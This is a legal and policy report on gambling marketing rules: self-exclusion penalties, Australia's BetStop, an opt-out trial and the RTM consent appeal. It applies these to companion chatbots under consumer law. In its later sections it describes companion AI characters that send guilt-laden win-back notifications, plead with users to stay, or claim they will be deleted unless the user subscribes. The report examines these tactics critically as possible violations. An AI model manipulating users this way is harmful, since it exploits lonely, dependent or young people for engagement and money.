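The best-known penalty for breaking the self-exclusion rule involves Sky Betting and Gaming, the trading name of Bonne Terre Limited. On 2 November 2021 the company emailed an offer of 100 free spins for a £5 bet to 249,159 people who had unsubscribed from its marketing and 41,395 who had self-excluded. The Gambling Commission's *£1.17m fine for marketing to vulnerable consumers* (2022) announced the penalty, about £4 per recipient. According to the Commission's *Sanction for Bonne Terre Limited* (2022), the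 company had breached both the self-exclusion code and the older consent rule.

The company got credit for cooperating and for acting to prevent a repeat. The Commission's chief executive, Andrew Rhodes, said the fine would have been "a lot higher" if the company had allowed any of the self-excluded customers to gamble. So the Commission could penalise the company for sending the messages without showing that they had brought anyone back or caused harm. This makes a regulator's job much easier, because it is very hard to prove why a particular person returned.

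CMS's *Gambling Commission imposes £1M penalty package on SkyBet* describes an earlier settlement by the same operator, in 2018, over self-exclusion failures, which included letting 736 self-excluded customers open duplicate accounts and gamble. Operators have told the Gambling Commission that mistaken mailings happened because staff used manual workarounds, ignored procedures or reused old customer lists.

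### Australia's national register

Australia launched its self-exclusion register, BetStop, in 2023. A single registration excludes a person from all of the country's roughly 150 licensed online and phone betting companies, according to the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which oversees the register. People can't choose which companies to include. Exclusion lasts from three months to a lifetime, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *BetStop*. The Straight's *Bookie warned over BetStop breach as self-exclusion numbers grow* reported that nearly 60,000 people had signed up.

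Britain also has a national scheme for online gambling, GamStop, but Australian law is stricter in several respects. British operators must take "all reasonable steps" to prevent marketing to self-excluded customers. According to ACMA's *FAQs for wagering providers*, an Australian company that markets to a registered person commits an offence unless it can prove that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The company must also close the person's account and can never reopen it, even after the exclusion ends. ACMA's *Four betting services breach gambling self-exclusion rules* (2025) reports that Ultrabet broke this rule by reopening a customer's account when their exclusion expired. Betting companies must also promote BetStop in their marketing messages, so an offer meant to bring a customer back has to include a link for self-excluding from the whole industry.

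In May 2025, Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, told betting companies in its *Compliance updates* that notifications from mobile apps count as "electronic messages". The law defines these as messages sent to an electronic address, and a notification has no obvious address. According to the law firm Allens, ACMA reasoned that a "push token" works like an email address or phone number, because Apple or Google generates it to direct a notification to a particular user of an app on a particular device.

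This is an interpretation of gambling law. Allens' *Emerging regulator views and enforcement risks in direct marketing and spam* notes that the ACMA had not yet considered push notifications under the Spam Act, but Allens thought it reasonably likely that the ACMA would take the same view under that Act. If it does, companion apps could be affected too, because the Spam Act also covers businesses outside gambling.

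The ACMA found that the bookmaker ReadyBet had sent 273 texts and push notifications to self-excluded people and had failed to promote BetStop in another 2,342 notifications, Focus Gaming News reported. ReadyBet had to commission an independent review of its marketing systems and train its staff.

The penalties haven't always matched the strictness of the rules. The ACMA's *PointsBet breaches spam and gambling self-exclusion laws* (2025) reports that PointsBet sent 508 marketing messages in August and September 2023 to people who had self-excluded through BetStop. The company paid A$500,800, but only for about 800 other messages that broke the spam laws, most of them emails without an unsubscribe function. The ACMA said it couldn't impose a financial penalty for the BetStop breaches because the matters were "complex and novel", so it accepted court-enforceable promises to review the company's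 systems and train its staff.

### Does stopping the messages reduce harm?

Most of these rules came into force before anyone had published an experiment on whether fewer messages lead to less harm. Earlier studies found that people who got more direct marketing also bet more. The review *What is the impact of sports‐related gambling advertising on gambling behaviour?* includes one study in which people harmed by gambling were more likely than others to say direct marketing had prompted unplanned spending. But operators may send more offers to customers who already bet heavily, and people who are losing money may go looking for offers.

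Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, tried to separate cause from effect. They recruited Australians who typically bet on sports or races at least once a fortnight and were willing to opt out of marketing from every betting company they used. They randomly assigned about 60% to opt out, while the rest kept receiving messages as usual. The opt-out group had to unsubscribe from emails, texts, notifications and calls, then send proof, such as a screenshot of a company's "we're sorry to see you go" message.

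Participants answered a survey every 48 hours for 14 days in August 2023, during a busy period for football and racing. They reported how many bets they had placed, how much they had staked, and whether they had experienced any of ten short-term harms, such as feeling distressed about their betting. The final comparison included 227 people, about half of whom scored as moderate-risk or problem gamblers.

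| Average outcome | Marketing as usual (131 people) | Opted out (96 people) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets over 14 days | 12.5 | 9.6 | 23% fewer |
| Amount staked over 14 days | A$185.50 | A$113.40 | 39% less |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | 67% fewer |

All three differences were statistically significant, but the trial was too small to estimate their size precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the number of bets runs from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly twice it, on the adjusted scale used in the analysis. The gap in bets narrowed over the fortnight, while the gaps in spending and harm showed no clear change.

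The most serious problem is that the researchers excluded more than half of the opt-out group. They assigned at least 247 people to it and removed 151 for not providing proof that they had opted out. Nobody in the other group had to meet a similar requirement. People who complete every company's unsubscribe process and send in the evidence are probably keener to cut down than people who don't. They may also have fewer betting accounts, which would make the task quicker. The two final groups were similar in age, gender and problem-gambling scores, but the published comparison doesn't cover motivation or number of accounts. Rockloff and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may have caused "minor imbalances", which seems too mild a description. Comparing everyone as originally assigned, whether or not they had opted out, would have avoided the problem.

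The results also rely on self-reports, and participants who had opted out knew it. Unsubscribing from every bookmaker may have prompted some of them to take a break, as the team acknowledges. Part of the effect would then come from the act of opting out rather than the absence of messages. The surveys covered only sports and race betting, so some people may have switched to other forms of gambling undetected. The team did not preregister its analysis plan and describes the analyses as exploratory. However, some people in the opt-out group probably still received marketing from third parties or accounts they had overlooked, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

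The trial also wasn't limited to win-back messages. All the participants bet regularly, and betting in both groups peaked at weekends. Rockloff and colleagues conclude that marketing makes people bet more when they would be betting anyway. Such marketing may work differently on someone who stopped months ago. The University of Bristol's *Study shows bombarding gamblers with offers greatly increases betting and gambling harm* includes an anecdote about messages aimed at shorter absences. Naman Jawaid, a former gambler who bet an average of £2,000 a day at his peak, recalls getting a free bet whenever he hadn't gambled for a few days.

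The trial's result is harder to apply to companion chatbots because betting companies' messages often include offers worth money, such as free bets. People who opt out lose those offers as well as the reminders. A notification that a character misses the user offers no money, so we can't tell from the trial whether stopping it would have a similar effect.

Even with these problems, the trial is some evidence that stopping messages can reduce harm, at least for a couple of weeks and among people willing to give the messages up. Rockloff goes further in the Bristol announcement, saying the study strengthens the case for tighter regulation and "potentially a complete ban". His co-author Philip Newall says that in its 2023 white paper the UK government saw little need to regulate marketing without evidence of a causal link, and that the trial changes that position.

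### Would an opt-in default have the same effect?

The trial doesn't show that an opt-in default, such as the one in code 5.1.12, reduces harm across a population, because everyone in its final opt-out group had turned the messages off. Under an opt-in rule, people can still turn them on, and those who most enjoy free bets are probably the most likely to do so. If those people are also the heaviest gamblers, the rule could greatly reduce the number of messages but do little to reduce harm.

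However, the trial's exclusions suggest why defaults matter. The 151 people excluded had all said they were willing to opt out of marketing, but they didn't complete the process or didn't prove that they had. If no marketing were the default, people wouldn't have to opt out.

*Evaluation update* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes a study by the National Centre for Social Research that covers Britain's direct-marketing change along with other gambling reforms. The study uses surveys of gamblers and operators, interviews, diaries kept by young people who gamble, and data from several companies. The Gambling Commission plans to publish a report by the end of 2026, but no results seem to be available as of early December. The researchers may find it hard to isolate the effect of the opt-in rule, because it applied to all the operators it covers from the same date, and other reforms, including stake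 limits for online slots, began at around the same time.

Some British politicians want to go much further. In September, the House of Lords Liaison Committee called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising, which it considers the most effective way to reduce harm (*Gambling Harm*, 2026). *UK rejects Lords' call for gambling ad ban* (Bjoerck, 2026) reports that the government rejected the ban and most of the committee's other proposals in November. The government did agree to close a legal gap that limits ministers' powers over online gambling adverts.

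Even a ban would mainly restrain companies that the regulator can reach. Norway strongly restricts direct marketing by its state-regulated gambling providers. But people interviewed there for *Direct Marketing Experiences Among Individuals With Current and Lifetime Gambling Disorder* described marketing that came mainly from online companies based abroad.

An opt-in rule also depends on the customer choosing freely, an assumption that a former Sky Betting customer known as RTM challenged in court.

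## Can a dependent user consent to being called back?

RTM, a problem gambler whose name the courts have kept private, had recovered by early 2019. He later sued Sky Betting and Gaming for tracking his gambling, profiling him and sending him offers that he said fed his compulsion and made him lose more money.

The case came to depend on whether he had consented. Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations ban most unsolicited marketing emails to individuals who haven't consented. They take their definition of consent from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, and the UK kept its own version of that law after Brexit. The same definition applies to a companion app that emails its users.

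### What RTM clicked

According to the Court of Appeal's *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. He got no direct marketing at first. The company's records show a change to his marketing preferences on 26 July, and offers began two days later. RTM could not remember opting in.

In spring 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, the company asked its customers to consent again. They had to scroll through new terms and tick two boxes, then do the same for a privacy notice. Customers the company had recorded as opted in could then opt out or "continue with my current preferences". According to the records, RTM ticked all four boxes and continued. He said if he had ticked anything, it was to make the material go away.

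In January 2025 the High Court found in RTM's favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had legal capacity, had clicked deliberately and had wanted the marketing, "even perhaps craved it". But she thought consent was valid only if the person had really understood and wanted what they agreed to, or had freely chosen not to look into it, as people do when they can't be bothered to read a privacy notice. She found that RTM had clicked through because he had to get past the notice to place a bet. She said the decision may have been "a fine balance".

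RTM's case was that he had never opted in, not that compulsive gambling had prevented him from consenting freely. The judge raised the question of free consent only towards the end of the company's closing submissions, and the Court of Appeal later held that this was unfair to the company.

### The appeal court's test

On 21 April 2026 three appeal judges unanimously overturned her decision. Lord Justice Warby, who gave the main judgment, held that a company must first show that the customer did something, such as ticking a box, that signalled agreement to the marketing. It must then show that this agreement probably met four conditions:

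- Freely given: the customer had a real choice. A Romanian telecoms company failed this condition by making customers who refused fill in an extra form.
- Specific: the customer agreed to this particular use of their data. People who signed up for a newsletter from the Brexit campaign Leave.EU had not agreed to adverts for insurance.
- Informed: the company explained clearly what it would do, in enough detail for a user to understand it.
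- Unambiguous: the action could not easily mean something else. A box ticked in advance fails, because the user may never have noticed it.

All four conditions are objective. A court considers the dealings between the company and the customer and the general nature of their relationship, not the individual customer's state of mind, so RTM's addiction had no bearing on whether he had consented.

The court also held that what the company knew about his addiction did not matter, which went further than Sky Betting had asked. Both the company and the Information Commissioner, Britain's data-protection regulator, had suggested that consent might fail if an operator knew, or should have known, that a customer had a gambling problem. Warby rejected this partly because a company would then have to prove either that the customer's judgement was sound or that it had no reason to think otherwise.

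### Protection against certainty

Collins Rice reasoned that tracking people and sending them targeted offers intrudes on their privacy, and that consent makes this lawful because people are entitled to decide which intrusions to accept. In her view, if a compulsion drives that decision and the marketing feeds the compulsion, ticking a box gives them very little protection. She accepted that operators could not identify every such customer, but thought a company marketing gambling had to bear that risk. She expected very few customers to bring a challenge if the process was well designed.

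Warby's main objection was that no company could be sure of complying with her test. Some customers have conditions that no outsider could detect, and the same problem would arise for a company selling alcohol or one whose customer was being forced to click by a blackmailer. The law generally holds adults with legal capacity to their unwise decisions. He also could not tell how impaired a choice had to be before it no longer counted as consent. He thought it was for the legislature to fill any gap in the existing protection for problem gamblers.

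He is persuasive about conditions that nobody could detect, but less so about customers whose problems the company can see. A test limited to what the operator knew or should have known would not require it to detect hidden conditions, and gambling operators already make that judgement when they decide who shows strong indicators of harm. But the wording of the law supports him. It defines consent as an "indication" of a person's wishes, and it would be odd if ticking the same box counted as consent for one company but not for a better-informed one.

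An objective test can still catch a lot of bad practice. Swansea University's *Nine in 10 UK gambling websites breaching data privacy law, study finds* (2026) reports that 86% of UK-licensed gambling websites were breaching the GDPR. Sky Betting accepted that its early method of getting consent to cookies was inadequate.

### What is still open

The Court of Appeal later decided that RTM's consent to direct marketing had been valid and sent his remaining claims to a different High Court judge, according to *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers and sets limits* (Lopez, 2026). Lopez is a partner at Wiggin, the law firm that acted for Sky Betting.

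One of those remaining claims is that the company used his data unfairly. The GDPR requires fairness as well as a lawful basis such as consent, and Warby suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company "knew or should have known" that something had overridden their will. The court did not decide the appeal on this point, so his suggestion does not bind other courts. The law firm Lewis Silkin thinks it may give claimants in many sectors a new argument, and Leiu, Corner and Mant also expect vulnerability to matter under the fairness principle. But a court would still have to investigate the customer's condition and what the company knew about it, an inquiry Warby thought unworkable for consent.

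Warby also left open the possibility that, if a customer has told the company about a condition that casts real doubt on their ability to choose freely, ticking a consent box later might not count as "unambiguous" consent. This could matter more for companion apps than for gambling, because a bookmaker usually has to infer a problem from deposits and losses, whereas a companion user may type "I can't stop talking to you" into the chat. It is unclear whether telling the chatbot counts as telling the company. An operator's defence that no employee read the message would be weak if its software used the same conversation to write a notification.

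On 28 September 2026 the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal "in part". The court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) lists three issues, including whether consent is purely objective, but doesn't specify which of them the permission covers. For now, the Court of Appeal's test is the law in England and Wales, but it doesn't bind courts in the EU. Warby relied heavily on judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, but none he discussed concerned a person with an addiction.

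### A duty not to send the message

If consent law ignores dependence, a dependent user who has ticked the consent box needs a rule that stops the messages anyway. The harm rule in British gambling licences does this for gamblers, but it doesn't apply to companion apps.

Negligence law, which compensates people for harm caused by carelessness, has so far given gamblers little help. 3VB's *Court of Appeal Judgment in "Landmark" Gambling Dispute* describes how the Court of Appeal dismissed a case in December 2025 brought by Mr Gibson, a former Betfair customer who said the company knew or should have known that he was a problem gambler. In November 2026 the High Court dismissed a claim by Luke Ashton's widow, who argued that Betfair's failure to respond to his gambling had contributed to his death. Bethan Lloyd, another Wiggin partner, said in iGaming Business' *Ashton suicide ruling narrows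 route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (2026) that the ruling limits the circumstances in which a court can find that an operator knew of a customer's disorder.

Such a claim would probably be at least as hard for a companion user, because researchers are still working out what dependence on a chatbot looks like. Gambling disorder, by contrast, is an established diagnosis, and operators have years of guidance on spotting it. Unless the Supreme Court restores some version of Collins Rice's test, or the fairness argument succeeds, a duty to stop messaging dependent companion users will have to come from new legislation or other areas of law.

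### Is a message from a character marketing?

The rules on marketing emails apply only if a message is marketing. A notification saying that a character "has been waiting for you" mentions no product or price. No court in the UK or the EU appears to have ruled on a message like this, so whether it counts as marketing depends on general definitions.

UK law defines direct marketing as advertising or marketing material directed to particular individuals, by whatever means. In *StWL v eprimo*, a 2021 case about adverts that appeared among the emails in a free inbox, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a message had a commercial purpose and reached the consumer directly and individually. By either standard, a notification that an operator schedules to bring back an absent user looks like marketing. Writing it in the character's voice doesn't change its purpose. An app funded by adverts, such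 as HiWaifu, earns money as soon as the user returns.

Operators can reasonably argue that some people choose a companion because it starts conversations, and that these users could see its messages as part of the service. This argument is convincing for messages the user has asked for, such as a good-morning text or a reminder to take medicine, but much less so for an "I miss you" sent after three days of silence, because that message has little purpose beyond bringing the user back.

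Which channels the British rule covers may be harder to settle than whether it covers messages in a character's voice. The rule applies to "electronic mail", which includes texts and other messages that are stored until the recipient collects them. An email or text in a character's voice would be covered if it is marketing. A push notification might be too, since it stays on the phone until the user deals with it. However, gambling regulators in Britain and Australia have treated push notifications differently. The British regulations also let companies email existing customers about similar products if they offer an easy way to opt out, and this exception might cover a companion app's paying subscribers.

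Even if a notification falls outside the marketing rules, the GDPR applies when the operator uses personal data to decide whom to message and what to write. The operator might rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of the user's consent. In RTM's case, Sky Betting's barrister accepted that a gambling company could not use this basis for marketing to someone it had reason to know was a problem gambler. A court might set a similar limit for companion apps, although one company's concession is not a precedent. RTM also argued that data revealing his addiction should get the extra protection the GDPR gives to sensitive information such as health data. The appeal court didn't decide this, but the argument would be stronger for a companion user's messages about self-harm or sex than for a list of bets.

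The way an app asks for permission matters even under an objective test. Linky's reward for turning on notifications probably leaves users a real choice. It would be harder to defend a character that asks for permission itself and acts hurt when the user refuses. Under European guidance quoted in the judgment, consent isn't free if there is "any element of compulsion, pressure or inability to exercise free will". A user could therefore challenge the pressure in the request without proving that they were dependent.

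### Consent by minors

Under Article 8 of the GDPR, a company that relies on consent to offer online services to a child under 16 needs a parent to give or authorise that consent, and must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did. Countries can lower the age to 13, as the UK did in its Data Protection Act 2018. The fictional 15-year-old with the 41-day streak could therefore agree alone in the UK, but would need a parent's agreement in a country that kept the age at 16.

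Warby used this rule to support his reading of consent. He reasoned that because the law specifically requires companies to make checks for children, it probably doesn't require similar checks for other vulnerable people. An age limit also gives companies more certainty than a test of dependence, because it is the same for every child in a country.

But Article 8 leaves large gaps. A parent who approves an app when the child signs up can't know whether the child will be dependent on it six months later. Teenagers above the age limit need no parental approval. If the operator relies on its legitimate interests rather than consent, Article 8 does not apply.

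Teenagers who can consent for themselves may have a better argument than a dependent adult that their consent was invalid. Warby accepted that a statement could be unambiguous to adults but not to children, and that the general characteristics of a group can affect whether its members choose freely. The law firm Slaughter and May similarly concludes that how a business must ask for consent depends on the kinds of people it deals with. A court could therefore expect an app with many 14-year-old users to ask more simply and with less pressure, without examining how attached any one of them had become.

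The marketing rules do not cover exit pressure, because a plea to stay appears inside a conversation the user has already opened. The user has not consented to the plea, but these rules do not require consent.

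## How has consumer law treated guilt, nagging and pretended affection?

Consumer law can cover a plea made inside a conversation, because it governs how a business treats its customers, not just how it markets to them. Legislators wrote most of it with adverts and salespeople in mind, so applying it to a chatbot means deciding whether the chatbot's behaviour is more like a lie or more like pressure. The law has well-tested remedies for lies but fewer precedents for pressure.

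### The American tests

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers are interpreting it reasonably. If a company targets a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.
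3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The FTC can find a practice unfair even if it involves no falsehood, but it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and a small loss counts if enough people suffer it. In 2014, for example, Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million after the FTC alleged that it had unfairly billed parents for purchases their children made in apps. But under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, emotional impact alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so making users feel guilty would not usually be enough.

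### The European tests

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices. A practice is misleading if it deceives the average consumer, even with accurate facts, and is likely to lead them to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and is likely to lead to such a decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure.

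The UK has kept essentially the same tests, now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Its Competition and Markets Authority can itself decide that a company broke the law and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a transactional decision need not be a purchase. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the decision to enter a shop can count. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive extends the term to continuing to use an online service, for example by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, a user who opens a companion app because of a notification has made a transactional decision, even if they pay nothing.

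The threshold for aggression is higher. *Orange Polska* (2019) concerned customers who had to sign a phone contract while the courier who had brought it waited. The Court of Justice held that the courier's presence was not aggressive in itself. It could become aggressive if the courier's conduct made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking enough to significantly impair their choice.

### Shaming and nagging

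Confirmshaming means wording the option to decline so that it shames the user who picks it. Nagging means repeatedly asking a user to do something they have already declined or ignored.

Amazon provides the best-known example of confirmshaming. To decline a Prime subscription, shoppers had to click a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had signed people up for Prime without their informed consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion and agreed to replace the button with a clear way to decline. The wording was only a small part of the case, so the settlement doesn't establish that shaming by itself is illegal.

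European law is more explicit about pleading. The 2005 directive blacklists practices that are always unfair, and several resemble what companion chatbots do. A trader may not tell consumers that its job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. A salesperson may not ignore a request to leave the consumer's home, or give the impression that the consumer can't leave the shop without signing a contract. These bans show that legislators have long treated guilt and exit pressure as improper ways to sell. But their wording is narrow. It doesn't literally cover a character that claims it will be deleted unless the user subscribes, or pressure to stay in a chat.

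The blacklist also bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by phone, email or other remote media. In *StWL v eprimo*, the Court of Justice held that this ban could cover adverts in an email inbox if they were shown often enough to people who had not consented to them. Linky's dozens of notifications a day could qualify, at least for users who never agreed to them, but three a week probably would not.

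### Invented admirers and fake friends

The closest American precedents involve companies that invented or promoted other people's interest in a user. The FTC has brought such cases over the dating services JDI Dating, Ashley Madison and Match, and over NGL and Sendit, two anonymous messaging apps popular with teenagers.

| Service | What it sent, and to whom | Legal claim about the messages | Outcome |
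|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating (2014) | Romantic messages from invented local members, to people with free accounts | Deception | Settled and paid $616,165 |
| Ashley Madison (2016) | Messages from invented women, to men who had not yet paid | Deception | Settled with the FTC and several states, and paid about $1.66 million in a case that also covered a data breach |
| Match (2019) | Emails announcing interest from accounts it had flagged as likely fraudulent, to non-subscribers | Deception, and unfairly exposing people to fraud | Judge dismissed these claims in 2022; Match paid $14 million in 2025 to settle others |
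| NGL (2024) | Invented anonymous messages such as "are you straight?", to users including teenagers | Deception | Settled for $5 million and agreed not to offer the app to minors |
| Sendit (2025) | Invented anonymous messages, some about sex or drugs, to users including children | Deception | FTC announced its suit in September 2025; its claims are allegations, not findings |

All five follow much the same pattern. A message arouses curiosity about someone who seems interested, and the user has to pay to reply or find out who sent it. NGL charged up to $9.99 a week to reveal senders, but paying users got only hints, such as the time of the message and the type of phone. All three conditions for deception are easy to meet when the sender doesn't exist, because the user reasonably but wrongly believes that a person wrote the message and pays because of that belief.

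JDI Dating put a small "VC" label on the profiles of its invented members, which it called "Virtual Cupids". The FTC argued that users were unlikely to notice or understand the label. A companion app would have the same problem if it disclosed that its characters are artificial only through an obscure icon or in its terms of service.

Match differs because it didn't write the fraudulent messages. It told non-subscribers that someone had shown interest, but when the same suspicious accounts messaged paying customers, it held the messages back until it had checked the accounts. The judge dismissed the claims because of Section 230, an American law that generally protects online services from liability for content other people provide. A companion operator would find that defence harder to use for its own chatbot's replies, since no other person wrote them.

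The FTC also brought an unfairness claim against NGL, alleging that the company marketed an anonymous messaging app to children and teenagers while knowing that such apps expose them to bullying. The agreed ban on serving minors is a useful precedent for companion chatbots because it addressed the product's risks to a particular age group as well as the company's false statements. However, NGL settled, so no court tested the unfairness theory.

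### Characters that pressure children

Regulators of children's games have dealt with characters that everyone knows are fictional. In 2013 the UK's Office of Fair Trading examined 38 online and app-based games. It objected to some that implied players would let down other players or characters if they didn't get something in the game. In January 2014 it published principles for the industry, under which games should not exploit a child's inexperience or credulity, or put undue pressure on a child to make a purchase. These practices are likely to affect younger children more.

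The principles interpreted existing law on aggressive practices, so the Office considered it enough that the cartoon character's disappointment could make children spend. It saw no need to show that they thought the character was alive.

EU and UK law also ban "direct exhortation" to children to buy something or persuade an adult to buy it for them. In 2015 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority applied the equivalent advertising rule to Moshi Monsters, a children's game that promoted paid membership with lines including "The Super Moshis need YOU". The Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games €1.125 million in 2024, half of it for urging children to buy items in *Fortnite* with phrases such as "Get it now".

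These bans are easy to enforce because the authority only has to read the words and decide whether they address children. But they cover only buying. A character that tells a 15-year-old "come back, I need you" is urging a free visit, so an authority would have to use the general test for aggression instead.

The tactic is common in apps for very young children. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Manipulative Design in Mobile Applications Used by Children* (Radesky et al., 2022) examined the 133 apps that 160 American children aged 3 to 5 used most. Most of the apps had features that encouraged longer play or more purchases. One was "parasocial relationship pressure", in which a character the child may feel attached to urges them to keep playing or to buy. Children whose parents had less education tended to use apps with more manipulative features.

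*Advertising in Young Children's Apps* (Meyer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study from the same research group, describes a character in Doctor Kids who began to cry if the child left the in-app shop without buying anything. Both studies recorded what the apps contained and did not test whether the tears affected what children did. Preschoolers are also much more likely than teenagers to treat a character as real, so the findings are weak evidence of how a 15-year-old would respond to a companion chatbot.

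### Is "I miss you" a false statement?

JDI Dating's users believed that a person was writing to them, but companion users who know that the character is software do not. It is hard to say what false belief "I miss you" would give them, since they may take it as fiction, like a line in a novel. An operator would argue that no reasonable adult is misled, and would probably be right about most adults.

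People can know that something is an AI and still believe it has feelings, though. Colombatto and Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* and found that 67% attributed at least some possibility of conscious experience to ChatGPT. An FTC lawyer could argue that "I miss you" reinforces this belief, and that a label saying "this is an AI" doesn't correct it. The FTC also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products. If "I miss you" counts as such a claim, the operator would need evidence that its system can miss anyone, and no operator has that evidence. A court might well find, however, that a character's dialogue is not a product claim.

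Other lines are easier to call false:

- "I was alone for three days" describes something that didn't happen, because a chatbot normally does nothing between messages except when the operator schedules a task.
- "They'll delete me if you don't subscribe" is a factual claim about the operator's plans, and an authority can check it.
- "Emma has sent you a photo" is false if there isn't one, even if the user knows that Emma is a character.
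- An operator's own advert that its companion truly cares is a product claim, made outside any role-play.

Deception law also fits poorly with the evidence on what keeps people talking, because a rule against false statements would remove some of the crudest lines but not the most effective tactic. The farewell reply that worked best in tests by De Freitas and colleagues, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", is true if the chatbot then says one more thing. "I exist solely for you" is more likely to count as false, but it worked least well, so an authority would find it harder to show that it was material.

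An unfairness claim avoids the argument over what the chatbot can feel, but it requires the FTC to prove injury. Eighty extra seconds of chat is not a substantial injury to one person, and an adult can avoid it by closing the app. The case is stronger if the user is dependent or a minor and the operator has reason to know it, because leaving is then harder and the possible harm includes lost sleep and money spent on a subscription. The FTC must also show that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. This may be the easiest condition to meet, since a chatbot can provide all the benefits of companionship and still let people leave. There is still no good evidence that particular tactics cause the harm.

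The European test for aggression seems the best fit. It requires pressure that significantly impairs a choice, but not a lie or a measurable injury. An operator arguably has a position of power over an attached user, because it controls their access to the character and holds a record of what they have confided. Knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment is also a factor in judging aggression under EU law. By contrast, the company's knowledge made no difference to the consent test in RTM's case. If a user wrote "I'm so lonely since the divorce" and the chatbot then sent messages begging them to stay, the operator would have real difficulty defending the practice.

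"Significantly impairs" is still a demanding standard. A single clingy goodbye is unlikely to meet it, but repeated pleading might if the user has said several times that they need to leave. No court appears to have decided such a case.

### What authorities have done about companion apps

The FTC has so far studied companion chatbots more than it has policed them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character.AI's developer Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

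The answers could fill many of the gaps in the public evidence, but the FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. It began a similar study of social media and video streaming companies in December 2020 and did not publish a report until September 2024. The orders left out Luka, which makes Replika, as well as Chai and MiniMax, so the study covers only part of the companion market.

In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed an FTC complaint alleging that Luka had used deceptive marketing to attract vulnerable people and had designed Replika to make users emotionally dependent. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as licensed therapists. That complaint is a more conventional deception case, since a false claim to a licence is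 easy to check and likely to affect whether people trust the advice. Anyone can file a complaint with the FTC, and the agency has no duty to act on it. It does not appear to have sued an operator for having a chatbot feign longing or pressure users not to leave.

Italy's data-protection regulator fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million under the GDPR, partly over inadequate age checks, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. The case concerned who could use the app and how the company handled their data, and did not decide whether the chatbot's pleading was lawful.

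### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every EU country. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it before it becomes law, and they may change it heavily. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

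Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms, which share content from their users with the public, so it probably doesn't cover a companion app that offers only private chats. The new ban would cover every trader with an online interface.

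The proposal also adds ten dark patterns to the blacklist of practices that are always unfair. A Chinese news report on a leaked draft, Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), lists all ten. Three are especially relevant here:

- presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, which is confirmshaming
- repeatedly asking users to change a decision they have already made, which is nagging
- faking a notification that someone has contacted the user, which is what NGL and Sendit allegedly did

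Most of the other seven concern prices, stock, subscriptions and checkout pages. An authority would not have to prove that any of the ten had caused harm in a particular case.

How far these three bans would apply to companion chatbots depends on details. "Your companion sent you a message" may not be a fake notification if the model has written one. A single "You're leaving already?" is not repeated asking, but a chatbot that objects to each of three goodbyes might break the rule. The Commission could add other patterns, such as guilt-inducing farewells, to the blacklist without a new law.

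### An off switch for simulated relationships

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among them. According to Eastmoney, the leaked draft was more specific and covered AI systems that simulate personal relationships to encourage people to keep interacting, as well as notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. Such notifications would include most win-back messages.

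Companies would mainly have to let adult users switch these features off, and would not have to remove them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the duty would apply to features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have expected to encourage it. The duty would still apply if nobody had written a chatbot's clingy replies, as long as the company should have foreseen that its model would produce them.

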